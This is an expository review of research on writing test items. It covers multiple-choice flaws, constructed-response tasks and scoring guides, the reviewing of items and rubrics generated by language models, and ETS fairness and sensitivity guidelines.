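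Flawed items can also help students pass. Tarrant and Ware (2008), in *Impact of item-writing flaws in multiple-choice questions on student achievement*, rescored ten examination papers from a Hong Kong nursing programme without the flawed items. According to Ali and Ruit's summary, fewer students passed on the unflawed items, but more scored 80% or above. The flawed items seem to have helped weak students pass and kept strong ones from the top marks. Pham and colleagues likewise report that flawed items disadvantaged high achievers but not low achievers, and were no harder on average than the others.

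Part of that pattern may come from having fewer items. A student expected to get 60% right will typically score within about six percentage points of that on a 60-item test, but within about nine on a 30-item test. Shortening a test therefore spreads the scores out, so more students can fall below the pass mark and more can score above 80%.

### Flaws in 7,126 science and mathematics items

Schmucker and Moore (2025), in *The Impact of Item-Writing Flaws on Difficulty and Discrimination*, studied 7,126 human-written items from CK-12, a US nonprofit that offers online courses for middle and high schools. They used responses from 448,000 students to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. Software applied the 19-criterion flaw checklist, and nobody checked its flags on these items.

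Items with more flags discriminated somewhat less well in physical science (correlation −0.28) and in life and earth science (−0.20), but there was no clear relationship in mathematics. The number of flags was almost unrelated to difficulty, partly because some flaws were associated with easier items and others with harder ones.

| Flag | Associated change in difficulty (b) |
|---|---|
| More than one correct option | −0.715 |
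| Longest option correct | −0.437 |
| "All of the above" | −0.364 |
| Negative stem | +0.413 |
| Grammatical cue | +0.455 |
| Convergence | +0.579 |

The scale is from the item response model introduced earlier. Suppose a person of average ability has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item with a discrimination of 1. Lowering the item's difficulty by 0.437 would raise that chance to 61%, and raising the difficulty by 0.413 would lower it to 40%.

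The figures for long keys and "all of the above" match what the textbooks would predict, but others in the table are odd. Grammatical cues and convergence are supposed to help people guess, yet the items with these flags were harder. Items flagged as having more than one correct option were easier, although a second defensible answer ought to make some good students lose the point. Schmucker and Moore suggest that clues in the wording give away the answer in such items. A simpler explanation is that the software often applies this flag wrongly, as they acknowledge that it has trouble deciding whether an item has a single correct answer.

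The researchers also trained statistical models to predict difficulty from the flags alone, using 80% of the items for training and the rest for testing. The best model's R-squared, the share of the variation in difficulty that it accounts for, was .216 over all subjects, .264 in life and earth science and .030 in mathematics. The flags therefore explain almost none of the variation in difficulty among mathematics items. That makes sense, because the difficulty of an algebra problem comes mostly from the algebra needed to solve it.

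A model can still be useful for finding items that are much too easy. At one setting, the model in Schmucker and Moore's study found 47% of the very easy items in life and earth science, and 80% of the items it flagged were very easy. The 3,792 items included 538 very easy ones, so a reviewer would receive about 317 items, about 254 of them very easy, and would not see the other 284 very easy items. No model was useful for finding items that were too hard.

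These results come from a single online platform. The researchers estimated difficulty separately for each of 1,033 topics, so the same value of b may not represent the same difficulty in different topics.

### Extra time on confusing items

Earlier studies mostly found weak or inconsistent links between flaws and difficulty. One of them, *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, examined 1,925 items from veterinary examinations, of which only 28.8% had no flaws. In *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* (2026), Moore suspected that such studies missed real effects because they counted flaws that make items harder together with flaws that make them easier.

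Moore therefore sorted the 19 flaws into three groups before looking at any results. Five flaws give clues, such as a correct answer that is longer than the other options, and should make an item quicker and easier to answer. Six cause confusion and should make an item slower and harder to answer: unclear wording, unfocused stems, gratuitous information, negative stems, vague terms and options out of order. The remaining eight, such as "all of the above", change the structure of the task, and their effects are hard to predict.

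The study covers 1,230 items from three sources, and software again flagged the flaws. Items with a confusing flaw took longer to answer in all three sources, after adjustment for the number of options and the length of the stem and options.

| Items | Number | Share with a confusing flaw | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing examination | 653 | 4.6% | 14.0% |
| Third-grade mathematics, China | 365 | 39.2% | 29.4% |
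| University database course, Australia | 212 | 41.5% | 18.9% |

Items on the medical examination took 86 seconds on average, so 14% is about 12 seconds. That matters on a timed test, although the figure comes from only 30 flagged items. The mathematics result is harder to interpret because the software checked a machine translation into English, while the pupils had answered the items in Chinese. Some of the confusing wording may therefore exist only in the translation. Moore answers that the effect was similar in the two sets originally written in English.

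Clues did not measurably speed people up in any of the three sets. This counts against part of the original idea, that the effects of clues and confusion on time cancelled out. Moore suggests that the software may flag clues that people don't notice, or that clues may help people answer correctly without saving them time.

The link to difficulty is weaker still. Moore found that medical items with confusing flaws tended to take longer to answer, and that items that took longer tended to be harder. The estimate for this statistical pathway from flaws to difficulty was 0.231, about 2.5 times the estimate for all flaws together. But the items flagged for confusing flaws were not harder overall, because among items that took equally long, those with confusing flaws were easier, which offset the pathway almost exactly. Difficult content also takes people longer, so the pathway may reflect the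 items' content as well as their wording.

The mathematics items showed no such pathway, and their response time and difficulty were almost unrelated. In the database course, "difficulty" was the instructors' rating of each item as easy, medium or hard. Items with confusing flaws were rated harder, but the difference in response time explained only about a tenth of that association.

### Why a flag's association is not the effect of a repair

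Suppose a teacher has 200 items. Students get 80% right on 100 recall questions and 50% right on 100 harder problems, and "all of the above" has no effect on difficulty. The teacher has used it in 40 of the recall questions but only ten of the problems. The items with "all of the above" will average 74% correct and the rest 62%, a gap of 12 points, because a larger share of them are recall questions. Deleting the phrase everywhere would not change the difficulty of any item.

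Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, point out that in both of the large studies, flagged items may also differ from the rest in subject, purpose, amount of reading or other flaws, and that the flags may be wrong. So a coefficient of −0.437 for long keys doesn't mean that shortening a key will raise the item's difficulty by 0.437.

They propose a paired experiment to measure the effect of a repair:

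1. Write a repaired version of each flawed item that tests the same learning objective and changes only the flaw.
2. Give each learner one version of the item, never both. Assigning the versions at random makes the groups comparable.
3. Include some identical *anchor items* for everyone. Differences on these reveal whether one group is stronger, and they put the results on a common scale.
4. Compare how the two versions perform.

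Moore and Diana warn against judging a repair by difficulty or speed alone. If the repair removes a clue, the item should get harder. In the earlier example of the stray "an", the proportion of correct answers would fall from 70% to 55% even though the item had improved. Higher discrimination is a more useful sign of improvement, but it can also mislead if the rest of the test is full of clues, because alert guessers then have high total scores too. Downing recommends using an independent measure of ability in such studies.

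The Adelaide experiment came close to this design. It had matched pairs, and each student saw only one version, but it had no anchor items and too few pairs for each flaw.

Ali and Ruit repaired real examination items and reused them with the next year's class. Average discrimination rose from 0.05 to 0.19 in the 21 items whose flaws they removed, and from 0.04 to 0.19 in another 11 items where they only replaced or deleted distractors that hardly anyone had chosen. Items chosen for their bad statistics often look better the next time by chance, so the 23 items left unchanged are a useful comparison. Their average discrimination went from 0.05 to 0.06. Difficulty changed little in the 21 items, with 86% correct before and 85% after.

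Removing flaws may not have caused the whole improvement, because Ali and Ruit also changed 14 of the 21 items to test application instead of recall. For example, a question about where the prostate gland lies became a case about a 72-year-old man with urinary problems, in which students first had to work out which organ was enlarged. The items' original writers could also refuse a revision, so the groups of items were not fully random.

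### Rules that rest on agreement

The evidence covers only a few of the 31 guidelines. Haladyna and colleagues drew on research as well as textbooks, but most research on individual rules has been about the number of options, negative stems, "none of the above" and "all of the above". Many of the other guidelines are still supported mainly by agreement among textbook authors.

A 2025 review, *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, concludes that the usefulness of the guidelines "has remained questionable". It also finds that the scholarly influence of the 2002 list has steadily declined, and that various attempts to help people follow the guidelines have produced no sustained improvement. Training may still help. Ali and Ruit cite a study of three US medical schools in which reviewers rated items by trained writers 4.24 out of 5 for quality and items by untrained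 writers 2.03. But these ratings are reviewers' opinions, which don't establish whether the items measure knowledge better.

Pham and colleagues defend the rules despite their mixed results, arguing that flaws with unpredictable effects threaten validity, so writers should avoid all of them. This argument goes further than their data, because ten pairs of items per flaw are too few to distinguish a flaw that helps on some items and hurts on others from a flaw that does nothing.

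Downing argues more convincingly that rewriting a flawed item takes little effort compared with the harm of wrongly failing a student. A teacher who spots "all of the above" can replace it in a minute, and even a small chance of a fairer score may justify that. The argument is weaker for expensive measures such as training a whole faculty, and Pham and colleagues themselves want schools to weigh the cost of workshops against other ways of improving assessment.

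The 2025 review still treats following the rules as a necessary first step towards better items, and notes that most item writers will never become measurement experts. It reduces the 31 guidelines to 13 and puts them in the order a writer would use them. The shorter list should be easier to follow, but the review shortened it by removing overlap, so the 13 are not necessarily the rules with the best evidence.

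## The rules for constructed-response items and their scoring guides

A constructed-response item lists no options, so its writer has to predict what test-takers will write. Most of the rules for this format are about predicting those responses well, and they have even less research behind them than the multiple-choice rules.

### Task, directions and scoring guide

A constructed-response item consists of a task to solve, directions on how to respond (for example, how much to write), and a scoring guide, also known as a rubric or mark scheme. *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005), written for ETS staff, advises reviewers to read all three together, along with sample responses. Otherwise they can't tell whether the directions match the way scorers will judge the answers.

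Each part can be flawed even when the others are sound. In *Improving the Quality of GCSE Assessment*, Pollitt, Ahmed and colleagues (2008) studied 1,913 items from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. One geography item reads "Photograph A shows a flood bank. Why was it built here?" Some pupils will explain what a flood bank is for, and others will explain why it stands in that spot. The scoring guide gives the point for "to prevent the houses from being flooded", so scorers have to guess whether "to prevent flooding" also earns it.

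Another item had a clear task but a vague scoring guide. Pupils had to explain, with sketches and notes, how to attach a part so that it could open and close. The guide allotted four points for a "suitable drawing" without describing what would earn three. A third item required pupils to explain one reason why advertising would matter to a business, but the guide gave both points for stating the reason, so pupils who spent time explaining it earned nothing extra.

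Pollitt and colleagues were looking for faults, so their sixty or so examples don't show how common each kind is. Their most useful idea is the "outcome space", the set of all possible answers to a question. Good answers that nobody expected cause trouble because the scoring guide doesn't cover them. To predict these answers, Pollitt and colleagues suggest imagining how an anxious borderline student would read the question. Subject experts often miss ambiguities that would mislead such a student.

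### How the faults differ from those of multiple-choice items

| Fault | What goes wrong | Nearest multiple-choice fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | People answer different questions | An unfocused stem, though the options may reveal what the writer meant |
| Unstated scoring criteria | People lose points for leaving out something that nobody asked for | None, since choosing the key always earns the point |
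| Irrelevant writing demands | Fluent or fast writers gain points | Too much reading |
| Optional questions of unequal difficulty | Scores depend on which question people choose | None, where everybody answers the same items |
| Unexpected good answers | A correct answer earns nothing | A second correct option, which a reviewer can at least see |

**Unstated criteria.** Baldwin and colleagues describe an essay task that asks people to explain their views on an environmental issue. A scoring guide that requires a certain number of examples for the top score is easy to apply, but it measures how many examples people give instead of how well they think and write.

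Telling people how scorers will judge their work can change the results considerably. *Resources for Assessment Development*, a bibliography for NCME (Hembry and Fina, 2010), summarises an experiment in which Fuchs and colleagues (2001) randomly assigned 16 primary-school classes to two groups. All the pupils took two mathematics performance assessments. Between the two, one group heard a short explanation of how such tests are structured and scored. The explanation had a dramatic effect on pupils working at or above their grade level, but no detectable effect on those below it. Some of the differences in the first set of scores therefore probably arose because some pupils did not know what the scorers wanted.

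**Irrelevant writing demands.** Pomplun and Sundbye (1999), also in that bibliography, examined about 500 answers to reading questions in a US state test. The number of words pupils wrote was related to their scores even after adjusting for correctness and other features. Girls and boys differed in how much they wrote, so rewarding length could favour one sex. However, longer answers may have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure.

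Baldwin and colleagues warn that keyboard skills may affect what test takers write, and that scorers may judge typed answers more severely than handwritten ones.

Suppose a test lets pupils choose between two questions, and those who choose question A average 12 points out of 20 while those who choose question B average 9. Question B may be harder, or weaker pupils may have preferred it, and you can't tell which from the averages. Baldwin and colleagues note that people don't always choose the task they would do best on, although having a choice probably makes the test seem fairer to them.

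A single fault also affects scores more in this format. The ETS series *R&D Connections* points out that people can answer many multiple-choice questions in a limited time, so their scores depend less on which questions they happen to get. On a test with four equally weighted essays, one bad prompt affects a quarter of the score.

### What the experts recommend

In *Recommendations for Preparing and Scoring Constructed-Response Items* (2007), Hogan and Murphy collected the advice in 25 textbooks and chapters, roughly as Haladyna and Downing had done for multiple-choice items. Twelve recommendations on preparing items each appeared in several sources, but only four of them appeared in at least half. Of the 13 such recommendations on scoring, five appeared in at least half. The experts agreed on little, and Hogan and Murphy called for research on whether the recommendations improve measurement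 and whether people follow them.

Haladyna and Rodriguez's 2013 book has ten guidelines for writing constructed-response items and eleven for scoring them. The Japan Association for Research on Testing gives both lists in a course handout, *テスト問題作成ガイドライン* (2016). Several of the writing guidelines repeat multiple-choice advice, such as proofreading and suiting the language to the test takers. Others are specific to constructed-response items: telling test takers what form the answer should take, telling them the scoring criteria, and not relying on unstated assumptions.

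ETS divides its guidance between two documents. Baldwin and colleagues cover the whole process, from planning the test to analysing the scores. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) adds detail on scoring by people and by software. It gives the scoring instructions the same importance as the task, because a good task is wasted if scorers cannot extract the evidence from the answers.

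These sources largely agree on what an item writer should do:

- Make the task and the expected form of the answer clear.
- Reward only what the test should measure. Haladyna and Rodriguez suggest scoring content and grammar separately.
- Write the scoring guide as part of the item, not afterwards.
- Try the guide on real answers and revise it before the test counts.

Pollitt and colleagues go further on the third point and recommend writing the guide before the question. The writer starts with the idea of the task, decides which answers it should produce, writes the guide, and words the question last. This seems sensible, because a writer who already knows what earns a point can word the question to ask for it. But they derived the procedure from the faults they had found, not from an experiment comparing the two orders.

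Experiments such as the one by Fuchs and colleagues are rare, and even advice is scarce for some purposes. *Twelve tips for developing effective marking schemes for constructed-response examination questions* (Chiavaroli and Pearce, 2024) observes that most writing on rubrics covers classroom use and feedback, and comparatively little covers examinations.

In a 2003 meta-analysis of 56 correlations between scores on multiple-choice and constructed-response items, Rodriguez found that the average correlation, corrected for unreliability, was close to 1 when the two formats used the same stem. An open-ended item that only removes the options from a multiple-choice item therefore measures much the same thing but costs more.

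Pilots are also less informative for constructed-response items. Baldwin and colleagues point out that people try less hard when a test doesn't count. DeMars (2000) found that raising the stakes improved scores more on constructed-response items than on multiple-choice ones, so an open-ended item may look harder in a pilot than it is when the test counts. When a pilot isn't possible, Baldwin and colleagues tell reviewers to write answers themselves and score them.

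### Choosing how to score

The item writer must decide early whether scorers will judge an answer in pieces or as a whole. In *analytic* scoring, scorers check for separate features, often with a yes or no for each. In *holistic* scoring, they give one score for overall quality, usually on a scale of four to ten levels. An analytic guide works best when the writer can name the features in advance. A scale should have no more levels than scorers can consistently tell apart.

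Klein and colleagues (1998) compared analytic and holistic scoring on three hands-on science tasks. Scorers using the analytic method agreed more on individual answers, but they took much longer. When scores were averaged over all the questions in a task, holistic scoring was just as reliable.

Essays are harder to score consistently than structured questions. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, a Cambridge study, reports that examiners generally agree more on structured, analytically scored questions. In *Assessing the assessors*, only one of nine university examiners arrived at the same grade category when essays were marked again. The top category in the marking scheme required a "thoughtful answer informed by wider reading", which leaves a lot to the examiner's judgment, and some examiners didn't use the scheme.

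### One prompt, revised and tested

Suppose the science teacher from the earlier example wants an open-ended item about boiling water on a mountain. The first draft is:

*Explain how cooking pasta is different on a high mountain. (2 points)*

The scoring guide accepts "any relevant explanation". A pupil could write that the wind blows out the stove and that somebody has to carry the pasta up. Both statements are relevant, and neither involves any physics. The teacher rewrites the prompt:

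*On a high mountain, pasta takes longer to cook in boiling water than it does at sea level. Explain why. Say how the boiling water is different and what causes the difference. One or two sentences are enough. Spelling and grammar do not count. (2 points)*

| Points | Answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | The boiling water is less hot than at sea level, and lower air pressure is the cause |
| 1 | Only one of these ideas |
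| 0 | Neither idea |

Every answer now seems to fit exactly one level. The teacher tests this on two answers that pupils might plausibly give.

The first answer is "The air is thinner so the water boils before it gets properly hot." The pupil clearly knows the water is less hot. But "thinner" might mean lower pressure or less oxygen, and lack of oxygen was a distractor in the multiple-choice version, so one scorer might give the answer two points and another only one. The teacher decides thin air alone is not enough, adds a note saying so to the guide, and gives the answer one point. Another teacher could reasonably accept it, as long as all the scorers do the same.

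The second is "There is less air pressure so the water boils at a lower temperature, which means you wait longer for it to boil." Both ideas are there, but the ending is wrong, because water on the same stove reaches a lower boiling point sooner, and the question was about pasta already in boiling water. A scorer who looks only for the two ideas gives two points. The teacher adds a second note that limits the score to one point if the answer makes a false statement about why the pasta cooks slowly. Pupils need to be told about this limit before the test, or it too becomes an unstated criterion.

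Published scoring guides have similar gaps. One item in WestEd's *Constructed Response Items Note Taking Template* (2020) is about a story in which a character's friend calls him "sharp". Pupils must choose another word to describe him and support it with evidence. Pupils get two points for an accurate word with related evidence, one for an accurate word without it, and none for an inaccurate word. The guide doesn't make clear whether "clever", which only repeats what the friend said, counts as another word.

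More notes would settle more cases, but Haladyna and Rodriguez warn against overly detailed conditions for a correct answer. The teacher should probably stop adding notes once real answers no longer cause disagreements.

### Reviewing a generated item

A language model can write a prompt, a model answer, a list of acceptable answers and a scoring guide in seconds. Each may look fine by itself, so the reviewer has to check them against one another:

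1. Answer the prompt before reading anything else. If the result is good but differs from the model answer, the prompt may be ambiguous or the list too short.
2. Score the model answer with the guide. It should earn full points without any knowledge that the prompt doesn't call for.
3. Do the same with every answer on the list.
4. Trace each criterion in the guide back to the words in the prompt that ask for it.
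5. Write a few borderline answers, and check that the guide gives each of them exactly one score.

Reviewers need to check a problem's clarity and level as well as its official answer. In *VeriMath* (2026), mathematics educators reviewed 83 generated problems, each with an answer and a worked solution. They judged most correct and relevant to the curriculum, but far fewer passed the whole review because many were unclear or at the wrong level.

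Reviewers should be especially careful with open-ended items made by deleting the options from multiple-choice ones. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) tested AI models on medical questions converted this way. It found 20 answers that were valid for the new wording but didn't match the old key, mostly because the deleted options had supplied context. A question about which statement is false has endless correct answers once the statements are gone. LLM judges tended to reject these valid answers.

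The same study found 14 answers with an error in extra material, like the second pasta answer. Human graders tended to reject an answer if they considered the error important, while LLM judges tended to accept it if the expected information was there. Human graders and LLM judges may therefore score such answers differently if the scoring guide doesn't cover them.

### Acceptable answers that the list leaves out

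Language models are better at judging single answers than at listing all the acceptable ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* with a task that requires almost no knowledge. They gave models 15 English words and a rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter. The models either listed all the words that fitted or judged each word separately. The largest model in the main comparison had an F1 score of 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing, where 1 means no omissions and no wrong inclusions.

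The models in that comparison were weak by the standards of late 2026, and they had to answer without reasoning first. When a stronger model, GPT-5.1, could reason first, the gap between judging and listing shrank from 0.26 to 0.01. That is reassuring for answers that follow from a short rule, such as the even numbers below 20, but less so for synonyms, which no short rule generates.

Omissions are also harder to catch than wrong inclusions. When the researchers planted errors in answer lists, models reviewing the lists noticed wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. People may well have the same trouble, because a reviewer can see a wrong entry but has to think of a missing one.

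Some of the same researchers ran into this problem in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to write English items for US grades 1 to 12. In the final run of 9,074 items, an LLM judge passed 99.1% of the multiple-choice items and 96.5% of the fill-in-the-blank items. LLM judges from other companies then checked a sample. Among the sampled fill-in-the-blank items that the first judge had passed, GPT-5.1 rejected 13, including 12 for an incomplete answer list, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 31, including 18 for that reason. The judges often disagreed with one another, and no students answered the items, so the true number of incomplete lists is unknown.

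Stricter instructions seemed to reduce one type of error but increase another. In a small manual check of failed grade 12 items, rules against extra answers cut wrong inclusions from eight to three, while omissions rose from two to four. Across all 43,227 scored items from the project, however, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* reports about ten omissions for every wrong inclusion. Both ratios are uncertain because that count relies on an LLM judge and the manual check covered only 10 to 12 items per round.

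*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that automatic graders that rely only on a list of reference answers give low scores to correct answers that aren't on the list. Averaging several graders doesn't help if they all use the same list.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what AI models know about early literacy, found synonyms missing from its list of accepted answers because many models kept giving them. Answers marked wrong that recur in a pilot are worth checking too. Chen, Lin and colleagues suggest judging answers by a stated criterion instead of trying to list every acceptable one.

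Another remedy is to check the list against answers already known to be correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues tried this with automatic checks that models had written for computer programs. Depending on the model, 58–92% of the sets of checks wrongly rejected correct programs. Keeping only the sets that accepted one known-correct program reduced this rate to about 5% or less, but meant discarding 61–95% of the sets. A teacher could use correct answers from last year's pupils, although one known answer would reveal much less about a list of synonyms than one correct program does about a set of checks.

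### Generated scoring guides

*Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (2026) describes a typical way of generating a scoring guide. One model writes descriptions of full-credit, partial-credit and no-credit answers, which must not overlap. A second model checks the descriptions and sends them back with an explanation until it accepts them. The published criteria forbid overlaps but don't explicitly forbid gaps between the levels, and unexpected answers tend to fall into those gaps.

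So far, generated guides have mostly done worse than human ones. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) replaced human-written guides with generated ones in software that scores short answers, and the software did not consistently perform as well. The researchers suggest that the generated guides left out important distinctions because the model had too little information about the task and the scoring conventions. *RubricRAG* (2026), which covers guides for judging chatbot answers, got better results by giving the model examples of guides for similar questions, but the generated guides were still worse than human-written ones.

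*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, also reports that generated guides were not as good as expert ones. It adds that the models in those comparisons had no reference solution, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The review recommends testing separately whether a guide measures what the task is about, whether scorers apply it correctly, and whether the final grades improve.

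Constructed-response items seem to have no accepted equivalent of the 19-criterion flaw checklist. Pollitt and colleagues sorted the problems they found into 25 subcategories, but these come from only three school subjects. Wayne RESA's *Item Review*, a one-page list from a Michigan education agency, covers alignment, readability, the prompt and the rubric. One of its questions is about the language of the response options, which constructed-response items don't have.

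Studies of generated items tend to use their own criteria. *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026) rates open-ended questions on openness, depth, relevance and clarity, and warns that both people and machines can misread openness and depth. ETS has not provided common criteria either, since McCaffrey and colleagues say that nobody should treat their best practices simply as a checklist.

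## Fairness and sensitivity guidelines

An item can have a clear stem, plausible distractors and a sound scoring guide but still put some people at a disadvantage because of its topic. Many test developers therefore also use fairness guidelines, or bias and sensitivity guidelines, and train reviewers to check items against them.

Much of this practice comes from ETS. Its staff began voluntarily reviewing tests for fairness in the 1960s. In 1980 ETS made the reviews mandatory and issued its first written guidelines, which it has revised about every five years since. The latest edition appears to be *Guidelines for Developing Fair Tests and Communications* (ETS, 2022). Its rules cover anything that ETS sends to 50 or more people outside the organisation, including news releases and posters. Several earlier editions had "Fairness Review" in the title, but ETS dropped "Review" to encourage people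 to think about fairness while they design a test, when changes are still easy to make.

Michael Zieky of ETS wrote about fairness review for other test developers in handbook chapters published in 2006, 2013 and 2016. Smarter Balanced, a consortium of US states and territories that share school tests in English and mathematics, drew on this work. Its *Bias and Sensitivity Guidelines* (2021) recommend Zieky's 2006 chapter and share some examples with the ETS guidelines. For instance, both warn reviewers not to reject a harmless depiction of a mother and child because it might upset somebody who has lost a parent. Because the two sets of guidelines are not independent, their agreement on a rule is weak evidence that the rule is right, as with the item-writing textbooks.

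### Fairness as equal validity

People use the word "fair" in many ways. A pupil may call a test unfair because one item covers a topic that nobody taught, even though the whole class has the same problem. Statisticians have proposed definitions based on the outcomes of using a test, but these contradict one another and require results from the finished test. ETS prefers a definition based on validity, under which a test is fair to the extent that the conclusions and decisions based on its scores are equally valid for different groups.

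Its main example is an item that is supposed to measure multiplication but asks for the number of metres in 1.8 kilometres. Suppose 80 out of 100 pupils in each of two groups can multiply 1.8 by 1,000, but 95% of the first group and 70% of the second know that a kilometre is 1,000 metres. If the two kinds of knowledge are unrelated, 76 pupils in the first group and 56 in the second will answer correctly. The whole 20-point gap comes from knowledge of the metric system, so the item is unfair to the second group. Adding "1 kilometre = 1,000 metres" to the stem should remove most of the gap. But if the test is meant to measure metric conversion, the original item is fair.

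If only 70% of the pupils in both groups knew the conversion, 56 in each would answer correctly, and ETS would call the item invalid but fair. Taken literally, the definition allows a test that measures nothing to be fair, as long as it is equally invalid for everyone. This matters little in practice, because ETS separately requires a test to measure the important parts of the construct.

Developers can also make a test unfair by leaving something out. If writing is important in a subject, then for a group that writes well, a test with only multiple-choice items is less fair than one that includes some writing.

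A test is not necessarily biased if one group scores lower than another, though many people believe it is. ETS gives the example of a tape measure, which is not biased just because it shows that adults are taller than children. Likewise, students who majored in mathematics do better on the quantitative part of the GRE than students who majored in English because they know more mathematics. Smarter Balanced quotes a 2001 article by Cole and Zieky, who wrote that if measurement specialists agree on anything about fairness, it is that "score differences alone are not proof of bias".

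A score gap between groups doesn't prove that a test is unfair. It may reflect a real difference in knowledge, a barrier in the items, or both, and these are hard to separate because there is no independent measure of something like mathematical ability to check the scores against. Equal scores don't prove that a test is fair either, since an unfair item can hide a real difference. ETS accepts that scores may reflect unequal opportunities in education, and it wants developers to investigate gaps. If two ways of measuring something are equally valid and practical, ETS tells developers to choose the one with the smaller gap.

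US professional standards now give test developers more responsibility for fairness. According to the Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing*, the 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* gave them only limited responsibility. The 2014 edition made fairness a foundation of testing, along with validity and reliability.

### Three kinds of irrelevant barrier

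ETS sorts the obstacles that reviewers should look for into irrelevant knowledge and skills, emotional reactions, and physical barriers.

The kilometre item requires irrelevant knowledge, as does a mathematics item that pupils can answer only if they know how many players are on a soccer team. Regional words such as "hoagie" for a sandwich cause a similar problem. ETS suggests that almost everyone of a suitable age knows "board", "boat" and "judge", but that developers should not assume the same of specialised words such as "joist", "sloop" and "subpoena".

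Some evidence supports these warnings. In *International Principles for the Fairness of Assessments*, a manual for test developers outside the United States, ETS (2016) reports that items requiring irrelevant knowledge of sports, the military or tools tended to be harder for women than for men with the same skill in the tested subject. ETS doesn't say how much harder.

Reading passages need a different approach because every passage must have a subject, and people read partly to learn new things. ETS allows unfamiliar subjects as long as the information needed to answer the items is common knowledge or in the passage. People with disabilities need not have had the experience a passage describes. A pupil who uses a wheelchair can understand a passage about a footrace, though a deaf pupil may struggle with an item about phonics.

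Emotional barriers arise when content upsets or angers people so much that they do worse on items they could otherwise answer. ETS asks reviewers to remember that test takers may be anxious and short of time. A passage that presents both sides of a controversy may still distract someone who strongly opposes one side. Offensive content is a problem even in a distractor, because anyone who chooses it presumably thinks that ETS considers it correct.

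The rules about upsetting content also protect a test's reputation. ETS acknowledges that some topics are bad for public relations, and Smarter Balanced argues that offensive material lowers confidence in a test even when it doesn't affect anyone's performance. These concerns are reasonable for organisations that depend on schools and state governments, but they aren't about validity. When a reviewer removes a passage because parents would complain, that doesn't show the passage would have distorted any scores.

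Physical barriers mostly affect people with disabilities. ETS distinguishes between parts of a test that are essential, helpful and unnecessary. A vision check is essential in a driving test, even though it is a barrier for people with poor sight. Drawings are helpful in an English test for people who share no other language, so developers may keep them if they make other arrangements for blind test takers. Tiny labels on a graph are unnecessary.

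Some of the rules about physical barriers are specific enough that a reviewer can apply them without guessing how anyone will feel. Developers should not use the numbers 1–10 and the letters A–J to label different things in one item, because braille uses the same symbols for both. They should avoid irrelevant Roman numerals, which screen readers can confuse with ordinary letters. They should also write "select" instead of "click on", since not everybody uses a mouse.

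### Topics to avoid and topics that need care

ETS lists more than forty topics that developers should avoid unless a topic is important for validity. The list includes abortion, suicide, torture, drug use, pandemics and witchcraft. ETS considers these topics very likely to cause a negative reaction, even when they are written about carefully.

For other topics, the treatment matters more than the subject. A passage about Japan may mention that Shinto and Buddhism are the country's two major religions, but it should not dwell on their beliefs. A sentence about a girl winning the science fair should not begin with "Surprisingly". ETS also objects to the sentence "All social workers should learn Spanish" because it assumes that no social worker grew up speaking Spanish.

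The boundary between the two lists is unclear. Slavery and human evolution are among the topics that need care, yet the advice is to avoid both unless they are important for validity. Smarter Balanced points out that a rule forbidding a topic is easy to apply, whereas people disagree about whether a writer has been careful enough. A cautious reviewer may therefore treat every sensitive topic as forbidden, and Smarter Balanced tells reviewers to check that they haven't.

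ETS warns about coded references to hate groups and drugs, including numbers such as 88, which some people use to mean "Heil Hitler", and 420, which has become associated with drug use. It suggests looking up names, numbers and images that seem odd or out of place. This is more sensible than rejecting every item that contains such a number, since 88 may just be the answer to a multiplication problem.

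No list of sensitive topics stays complete, because a terrorist attack or natural disaster may make a previously harmless item distressing. ETS suggests searching existing items for key words after such events.

For school tests, ETS also avoids topics that its state clients have asked it to exclude. Depending on the state, these may include dinosaurs, birthday celebrations, labour unions, theme parks and the expression "gee whiz". Critics have called lists like this censorship. Many entries seem to reflect what adults in a particular state will accept more than what would stop a child from answering correctly.

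### Disease symptoms in two tests

ETS calls its guidelines flexible and warns against applying them too strictly or too loosely. For example, it says a detailed description of disease symptoms would be unacceptable in a school reading test but may be necessary in a test for doctors.

Suppose a writer has a paragraph about a four-year-old with measles. It describes the high fever, the rash spreading down from the face, and the child struggling to breathe. The table applies the main factors that ETS tells reviewers to consider.

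| Factor | Reading test for ten-year-olds | Licensing test for doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Importance for validity | Low: a passage about bridges would measure reading just as well | High: doctors must recognise the disease |
| Stakes | Depend on the test: the rules are looser if it doesn't report individual scores | High, which calls for strictness |
| Age and experience | Young children, which calls for strictness | Adults who are used to seeing sick patients |
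| Directness | It directly describes a child's suffering | The same |
| Extent | Pupils must dwell on it to answer several items | A few lines in one item |
| Client preference | Some states restrict material about serious illness | A medical board will probably want realistic cases |
| Likely decision | Reject | Accept |

The factors conflict. High stakes and directness both count against the paragraph in the doctors' test. ETS gives no weights for combining the factors, but importance for validity overrides the others. Developers may test any topic important for validity if no similarly important substitute is available.

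Small changes could reverse either decision. The paragraph might be acceptable in a school science test if the state's standards require pupils to learn about infectious disease, though the writer should probably cut the description of the struggle to breathe. The reading test could include a story in which a boy stays at home with a cough. In the doctors' test, an item that requires only a dosage calculation doesn't need the symptoms, so the usual objections to upsetting material would apply. A biography of Edward Jenner, the pioneer of vaccination, might cause problems even without describing symptoms, because ETS lists vaccination among the topics that some states find controversial.

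Two other ETS examples show how much directness and extent can matter. A mathematics item may be about the average speed of a car, even though some test takers will have been in car accidents, but it shouldn't be about the average number of children killed in car accidents each year. A passage may mention that a cat killed a wild bird, but it shouldn't describe the killing in graphic detail.

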